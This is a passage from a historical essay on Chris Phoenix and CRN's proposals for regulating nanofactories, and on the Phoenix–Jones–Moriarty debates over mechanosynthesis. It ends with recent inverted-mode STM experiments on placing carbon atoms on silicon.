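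Phoenix still opposed bans, for the same reason as before, but he had changed his mind about how much anyone could foresee. In 2002 he had said that people could no more predict the inventions behind a runaway replicator than Leonardo da Vinci could have predicted the internal combustion engine. A year later he had a detailed design for a nanofactory, which probably made him confident enough to propose rules for one.

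### The restricted nanofactory

Phoenix and Treder separated control of the factory from control of its products, whereas most discussion of regulation had assumed a single scale from a total ban to no rules at all. They argued that almost anyone could safely own a factory that would make only approved products.

Their scheme depends on the factory being a single sealed machine. Its tools work only inside it, and all their instructions arrive through one interface, so the restrictions can go there. Each time an owner wants to make something, the factory must get permission from a central controller. It accepts only designs from a central library, identified by a cryptographic signature that outsiders cannot forge. A design can carry its own conditions. For example, the factory might make a medical tool only at a doctor's request, or a commercial product only after payment.

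The factory also alerts its controller if somebody tries to open it, and Phoenix and Treder expected the police to arrest the person immediately. The controller can switch off every factory of a given model if a security flaw turns up. In the strictest version, a factory disables itself permanently if it loses its connection.

Designers could arrange the standard blocks as they liked, but they could not change what was inside one. None of the available blocks would contain tools for building molecules, so nobody could combine them into a new kind of nanofactory. Software would check each product's strength, stored energy and computing power, and approve many designs without human help. Even children could invent things with the simplest design kits. More powerful products would need a certified engineer and a safety review like those for drugs or electrical goods.

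Finally, the administration would distribute nanofactories widely and let them copy themselves, partly for humanitarian reasons and partly for security. People who could not get a legal nanofactory would want an illegal one, and a second development project would be easier and more dangerous than the first.

Phoenix and Treder thought they could make the controls "virtually unbreakable" with the methods used in smart cards and in copy protection for music and films. Copy protection was a discouraging precedent, since hackers had broken the encryption on DVDs in 1999. A film studio can survive some piracy, but Phoenix and Treder recognised that one person who got round a nanofactory's controls could make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies of it. Every legal factory would also be able to copy itself, so it would already contain the ability that the controls were meant to keep from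 its owner.

Requiring a permanent connection could also undermine emergency aid, which Phoenix and Treder wanted nanofactories to supply. Under the strictest version, an earthquake that cut the network would destroy every factory in the area just when people needed them.

Robert Freitas arrived at a similar policy, but expected ordinary institutions to cope better. In *Molecular Manufacturing: Too Dangerous to Allow?* (2006), he answered people who wanted to block the research, naming Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, and Sean Howard, whose Pari Center article *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* appeals to the arms-control system to deal with new weapons. Freitas argued that a ban would fail, and would mainly slow down the responsible groups who might develop defences. He borrowed an example from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Britain banned private experiments with explosives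 and rockets in 1875, and German missiles later hit London. The example is rather weak, since the missiles came nearly seventy years after the law.

Freitas wanted governments to ban the most dangerous systems, such as machines that could copy themselves in the wild, and to regulate the rest according to risk. He said societies already treat explosives this way, letting anyone buy a highway flare but restricting high-yield plastic explosives to military specialists. He agreed with CRN that planning ahead was essential. But societies worked out the categories for explosives over many decades, often after accidents, and CRN argued that governments would not have that long with nanofactories. Freitas's safe designs would also do more to prevent accidents than war. Phoenix and Drexler, in a passage he quoted from their 2004 paper, considered weapons the greater problem.

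### Monopoly and surveillance

CRN's definition of responsible nanotechnology, which Treder restated on the blog in November 2006, has five parts:

- take effective precautions against a new arms race
- prevent a monopoly by one nation, one bloc of nations or one multinational corporation
- share the benefits as widely as possible
- adopt sensible global regulations on environmental effects
- guard against severe economic disruption and the suffering it would cause

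The second part is hard to reconcile with a central library that approves every product in the world. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since an international administration is not a nation, a bloc or a company, but the administration would have a monopoly on approving products, and whoever gained control of it could switch off other people's factories. Phoenix's three systems were partly meant to prevent this by dividing the work among organisations that could check each other. Treder, however, warned in 2005 that separate policy efforts would get in each other's way and let risks slip through, though he also said that no single organisation could make a complete policy. CRN therefore needed several bodies that acted together on security but stayed independent enough to resist each other, and it never worked out in detail how this would work.

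Surveillance raised a similar problem. In IEET's *A Time to Prepare*, Treder estimated that a nanofactory could build networked computers for everyone in the world for less than a million dollars, and enough networked cameras for governments to watch people's every move for another million. Phoenix worried about surveillance by criminals and neighbours as well as governments.

Yet CRN's scheme also relied on surveillance. The factories would report their location and any tampering, and their products might carry tracking devices. CRN could defend this as the lesser evil because it mostly meant watching machines. Phoenix thought that once weapons, or the means of making them, had spread, stopping guerrillas from using them would require inspecting "literally every cubic millimeter" or continuously watching whole populations. CRN had warned about that kind of surveillance, but its scheme would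 have to fall back on it if the locks on the factories failed.

### "The Need for Limits"

Phoenix (2006), in *The Need For Limits*, conceded that many plans, including CRN's own, assumed that a larger system such as the rule of law would survive to carry them out. But people with nanofactories might be powerful enough to make their own law. The factory's signature check is no use if nobody can discipline whoever controls the library.

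He considered other things that might restrain them and rejected each one. Natural goodness would not be enough, because a few people would cheat and others would join them rather than be taken advantage of. Enlightenment morality might be fading. He thought it had flourished while machines made each worker several times more productive, and so made individual people valuable, but automation was now reducing the need for them. He offered little evidence for this sweeping historical claim. He also thought competition between leaders would probably end with one winner and massive oppression.

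He also mentioned some more exotic ideas, all of which he said had problems. Drexler had proposed an "active shield" of defensive technology. Others wanted an AI to govern, but had not explained how to build limits into it. Phoenix himself had suggested a government of people who had agreed to have their biochemistry changed to restrain some of their impulses.

He had more hope for openness, and cited the writer David Brin's idea of "reciprocal accountability". He noted that democracies rarely have famines or go to war with each other. But openness works only if the public keeps paying attention, and he wondered whether rulers would still listen to people whose labour they no longer needed. The essay ends without a solution to what he called perhaps the biggest problem, how to create "a system of near-absolute power that will not become corrupt".

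By 2014 he no longer favoured a large official programme. He told GiveWell that a loose public community of hobbyists and academics would develop the technology more safely than a government working in secret, and GiveWell's notes record this as a reversal of his earlier position. He argued that the hobbyists would work gradually and without a military purpose, that no country would be likely to get far enough ahead to frighten the others, and that society would have time to adjust.

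This approach deals with policy lag by slowing the technology down instead of speeding up the institutions. It also gives up much of what Phoenix wanted in 2003, when he warned that development in many laboratories would be "almost impossible to control" and worried about irresponsible hobbyists. Governments also might not stand aside once hobbyists had shown that the technology worked. Phoenix suggested that a private funder gather experts to check his analysis and decide whether the technology was too dangerous to pursue even this way.

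## The debates over whether it could work

Phoenix's timetables all started from a machine that could already place atoms reliably. In 2004 and 2005 he argued about whether anyone could build one, mostly on his own blog and on Richard Jones's Soft Machines. Jones thought Drexler's scheme would be much harder than its supporters admitted, though he did not think it broke any law of physics. He thought engineers would get further by copying the methods of living cells.

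### Why life never made graphite

Phoenix asked Jones why life had never made graphite because he doubted that cells were such a good model. If evolution had missed a material that strong, it might also have missed other good ways of building at the nanoscale. Jones gave three answers on Soft Machines.

He agreed that evolution does not always find the best solution, but he thought its solutions come closer to the best at smaller scales. Molecular machines were the first things life had to develop, so evolution has had the longest time to improve them, and it had almost no existing parts to work around. To produce the eye, by contrast, it had to adapt parts that had evolved for other purposes.

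His second answer was that strength is only one property among many. A small organism usually needs toughness and the ability to heal more than strength, and it has to make its materials without using too much energy. Spider silk, tendon and the shells of diatoms (single-celled algae) suit their purposes well.

Finally, Jones pointed out that a material's strength depends on its flaws rather than on the bonds that make it stiff. To benefit from graphite, an organism would need large pieces with hardly any flaws. Avoiding flaws is difficult in a sheet and much easier in a long chain molecule, which organisms use when they need strength.

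The first answer is convincing for jobs that cells do, but less so for a sealed factory working on purified raw materials, since no cell has had to work that way. The second explains why organisms can manage without graphite, but engineers may want different things. The third was the most awkward for Phoenix, because his products needed nearly perfect diamond. He expected to make it by placing every atom deliberately, so the answer depended on how accurately a machine could do that.

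### "Matter is not digital"

In February 2005, on Soft Machines, Jones questioned Drexler's comparison of general-purpose manufacturing to general-purpose computing. One computer can run a spreadsheet, play music and show a film because ones and zeros can represent all three. Jones saw no such code for material things, and his closing slogan was "Matter is not digital." He argued that a simple factory would need very few basic operations, preferably one. That would limit it to a few materials, but products need many different properties. Diamond, for example, is strong and stiff, but its electronic properties make it unsuitable for solar cells, and Jones doubted that it would be very compatible with the body.

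Phoenix answered by comparing chemical bonds to transistors. A transistor in a digital circuit turns a slightly wrong voltage into a clean one or zero, so small errors do not build up. Phoenix argued that bonding atoms behave similarly. Once a tool pushes an atom close enough to its place, the forces between the atoms make it "snap" into position. A machine could therefore make products as precise as itself, including other machines.

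Jones replied that the bonds in a material, unlike the transistors in a microprocessor, are not all the same. A bond at the edge of a step behaves differently from one in the middle of a flat surface, even if every atom is carbon, so an operation that works in one place may fail in another. Phoenix's short list of instructions would then become a "rapidly proliferating babel" of operations, and somebody would have to develop each one separately.

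Phoenix thought Jones had misunderstood the comparison. He had meant only that bonds and transistors both correct small errors, not that all bonds are alike. He likened a bonding operation to a computer instruction such as "add", which a programmer can use with different numbers. Similarly, a few tools could approach the surface along slightly different paths to suit slightly different surroundings.

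They also disagreed about how much a factory with few materials could make. Phoenix proposed a small set of standard parts. A microscopic truss, for instance, could be stiff or springy depending on its design, and switches and motors could imitate many other materials. Christine Peterson replied for the Foresight Institute that if a material can exist, it is unclear why molecular machines could not make it, though she noted possible exceptions.

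Both men conceded some points. Jones accepted that trusses and switches could imitate a wide range of mechanical properties, but he thought new structural materials would not change the world, since people still build with brick and steel when better materials exist. A commenter objected that early electronic computers had changed a great deal just by doing the same sums as mechanical calculators faster and more cheaply. Jones called this a fair point and added the example of solar cells at a tenth of the price. Phoenix admitted that nobody knew how hard it would be to make surfaces that recognise any chosen molecule, an ability Jones considered essential for medicine. Phoenix also agreed that a more flexible approach to materials might be far more efficient than his, but he expected his to win because it would be easier to design for, just as programmers waste most of a computer's power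 to save themselves work.

That is a good reason to accept wasteful products, but it does not address the objection about bonds. Only experiments could show whether adapting a tool that works at one site to the next would take a small adjustment or months of new chemistry.

### The letters between Phoenix and Moriarty

Phoenix had already spent the winter arguing about exactly this with Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham whose group moved single molecules with scanning probe microscopes. Moriarty had criticised Drexler's ideas at an event with Jones at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London. Phoenix read Jones's account and asked Moriarty to explain himself more fully. Moriarty sent him an eight-page letter, which Jones published in December 2004 in a post called *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*

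Supporters of molecular manufacturing often complained, with some reason, that scientists dismissed it without engaging with the details. The best-known critic, the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley, had argued that robot arms could never steer all the atoms in a reaction along the right path. Jones was also a sceptic, but he thought this argument would make ordinary chemistry impossible too, since chemicals in a flask react without anything steering them. He compared a reaction to crossing from one valley to another over a mountain pass. The shape of the landscape largely determines the route, and holding one of the molecules in place only makes the crossing simpler.

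Moriarty's letter was much more specific. It focused on Robert Freitas's proposal for making the first tool, a small molecule that would hold a pair of carbon atoms and set them down on a diamond surface. To give the molecule a handle big enough for a microscope to hold, Freitas suggested growing a diamond crystal on it from hot gas, in the shape of an upside-down pyramid. Moriarty doubted that the crystal would grow into that shape, and Jones thought it very probably would not. Phoenix pointed out that Freitas had a second method, pressing a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and letting it stick. But Freitas had called the resulting tool inferior because nobody could control how the molecule attached. Moriarty also corrected Phoenix for writing that an experiment had already demonstrated the first method. The experimenters had grown diamond from seed molecules, but not in the shape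 of upside-down pyramids.

This reflected a general problem with surfaces. Atoms at a crystal's surface lack neighbours on one side, which leaves them with unused bonds. They tend to shift and bond with each other, which physicists call reconstruction. A machine designed around the regular crystal pattern would then be aimed at the wrong positions. Phoenix had written on his blog that if one surface reconstructs, engineers should "just choose a different surface". Moriarty asked whether Phoenix realised how few surfaces do not reconstruct. Covering the surface with hydrogen helps because it uses up the spare bonds, but it also narrows the choice of materials and adds a step each time the machine needs a bare spot.

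The same physics applies to the tools. Drexler had drawn a reaction in which two pointed tools reach one spot from different directions. Moriarty said real tips would be too blunt, and that even future technology could not give them whatever shape an engineer liked, because surface energy limits which shapes are stable. One reader, Hal Finney, protested that the drawing showed a mature technology and should not be judged by the tips of 2005. Finney was right about what the drawing showed, but Moriarty's objection concerned permanent limits.

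Moriarty worried most about reliability. In a simulation, the tool that Freitas and Merkle had designed placed its carbon pair successfully only about 20 per cent of the time. Trying again would not always help, since a molecule might stick in the wrong position and not come off. Phoenix agreed that this tool was unsuitable and put his hopes in a new design of Drexler's that should release the carbon more readily. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones later described the resulting paper by Drexler and Allis as encouraging, restated his own doubts as research questions, and complained that simulation had dominated the field for too long.

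Phoenix often argued, in effect, that if one method failed, another might work. Jones and Moriarty found this exasperating. The logic is sound, since one working method would be enough, but it doesn't show how long finding one would take, and Phoenix's warnings depended on finding one soon. Jones said the details determine whether something arrives in ten years, in fifty or never.

#### What counts as mechanosynthesis

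Much of the correspondence concerned the definition of "mechanosynthesis". Moriarty wanted to reserve the term for reactions driven by mechanical positioning, with a tool molecule chosen in advance and of known structure. That definition excluded most of the experiments enthusiasts cited. Researchers could already pull hydrogen atoms off silicon with an electric field from a metal tip, but Moriarty said nobody had done it with the basic tool in Drexler's book, a reactive pair of carbon atoms called an ethynyl radical. Phoenix preferred a broad definition that would leave other routes open.

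Jones thought there was a place for both, as long as nobody used evidence for the broad idea to support the narrow one. Living cells prove that molecular machines are possible, but not that diamond ones are. As the arguments went on, Phoenix became more willing to give up diamond, and he suggested other hard crystals, silica built by enzymes under water, and biological polymers. He said he would consider Drexler vindicated by any set of molecular machines that could rapidly make the material for more such machines and for useful products. Jones answered that this would vindicate the general vision of *Engines of Creation*, but not the diamond machinery of *Nanosystems*. Phoenix opened the paper that CRN published that March by saying that any of several diverse pathways might lead to molecular manufacturing.

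Phoenix also retreated on the range of things molecular machines could build. Moriarty had collected statements by Drexler and his colleagues that the machines would build "almost anything", using elements from the whole periodic table. Phoenix replied that this range did not matter much, because a factory could be very useful with a few reactions and hardly any atoms heavier than chlorine. That brought him closer to Moriarty than either of them seemed to notice. In a later interview, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Moriarty said that Drexler had chosen his material carefully and cleverly, but he objected to the claim that the method would extend to practically every other material.

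#### How it ended

Jones released all 56 pages of the correspondence in January 2005, in a second post called *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* Moriarty and Freitas had agreed to continue in private as collaborators and to send any results to a scientific journal. Moriarty stressed that collaborating was not an endorsement and that the debate had made him a firmer critic. He was willing to try one or two steps in the laboratory if someone found a plausible method. But he called it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect even a basic system, with one tip to remove hydrogen and another to add carbon, within five years.

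*Let’s Learn to Walk Before Trying to Terraform Titan*, a blog post published soon afterwards, welcomed the exchange as a first step but regretted that it had turned acrimonious. The tone got worse during the dispute over digital matter. When Phoenix suggested silicon carbide as one of the alternatives to diamond, Moriarty asked whether he knew how many different ways its surface reconstructs. Moriarty then withdrew, proposing that they wait ten more years to see how far anyone had got.

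### What laboratories can do now

It took about twenty. The results come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has funding from the Canadian government. Freitas, Merkle and Allis helped write the paper.

In scanning tunneling microscopy, a sharp tip normally scans a flat surface, but the tip's exact structure is hard to know. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this problem. The researchers gave the probe a flat, clean silicon end and scattered tall molecules over the surface below. Each molecule stands on three legs and carries a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped with iodine. It acts as a sharp tip that images the probe, and it can also react with the probe, so the molecules serve as tools for working on the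 probe. The researchers change tools by lining up another molecule with the same spot.

They first covered the end of the probe with hydrogen. Then they removed the iodine from one molecule, leaving an ethynyl radical, and set the voltage to zero. They moved the probe toward the molecule in small steps until a hydrogen atom jumped across. This worked in 27 of 28 trials, at 4.4 degrees above absolute zero. The experiment meets Moriarty's strict definition and uses the tool he had said was still missing, though on silicon instead of diamond.

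Adding atoms came next. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used pulses of voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms, then pressed a molecule against the gap at zero voltage. When they pulled it away, its carbon pair stayed behind. Their largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also added second pairs on top of the first to make four-carbon chains, and built two of these side by side in four steps:

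| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps are independent, all four would succeed about 70 per cent of the time.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same molecule on silicon with no hydrogen on it. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The carbon that stayed could settle in any of three arrangements. They could rarely plan more than about five steps in a row. They then redesigned the molecule, replacing the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom and shortening the legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute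 zero and all 100 at 77 degrees above. They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms.

These results support Phoenix's claim, in the argument about digital matter, that atoms snap into place. In the simulations by Cowie and colleagues, the carbon pair falls into position by itself once the tool lets go. But snapping preserves precision only if the pair has a single place to go. Bare silicon had several, and the hydrogen coating blocked all but one. Phoenix had suggested much the same remedy in the comments on *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, where he recommended low temperatures and a coated surface with hydrogen removed only where the next carbon should go.

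Jones was right that surroundings matter. The same tool behaved differently on coated and bare silicon, and a small redesign turned a tool that usually added carbon into one that only removed silicon. Still, one kind of molecule carried out all four steps in the table, so the number of operations has not grown sharply so far. Eighteen atoms on a flat surface are too few to show what would happen on a complicated three-dimensional part.

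This is still a very long way from a nanofactory. Phoenix's fabricators would need to make fewer than one error in about 43 billion operations for the spare parts to be enough, while about one in 15 of the attempts in the table failed. Even the perfect record for removing silicon is weak evidence of the reliability needed, because a tool that failed 1 per cent of the time would have about a one in five chance of completing 163 attempts without a failure.

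The Ottawa researchers also scan the site after each attempt, whereas Phoenix's fabricators would not check their work. Scanning lets the researchers repair some mistakes, as when Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left on the surface. A factory that checked its work could tolerate many more errors, but it would need sensors and lose much of the speed and simplicity that Phoenix was counting on.

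In 2003 Phoenix thought molecular manufacturing would very likely arrive within three decades, and perhaps within ten years. It did not arrive within ten years, and the three decades end in 2033. Researchers have now reached the first milestone he described in 2005, digital control of precise molecular assembly, but only on a small scale and at very low temperatures. The second requires a system that can build more systems like itself, but in Ottawa chemists still make the tool molecules by ordinary synthesis, and engineers etch the probes from silicon wafers.
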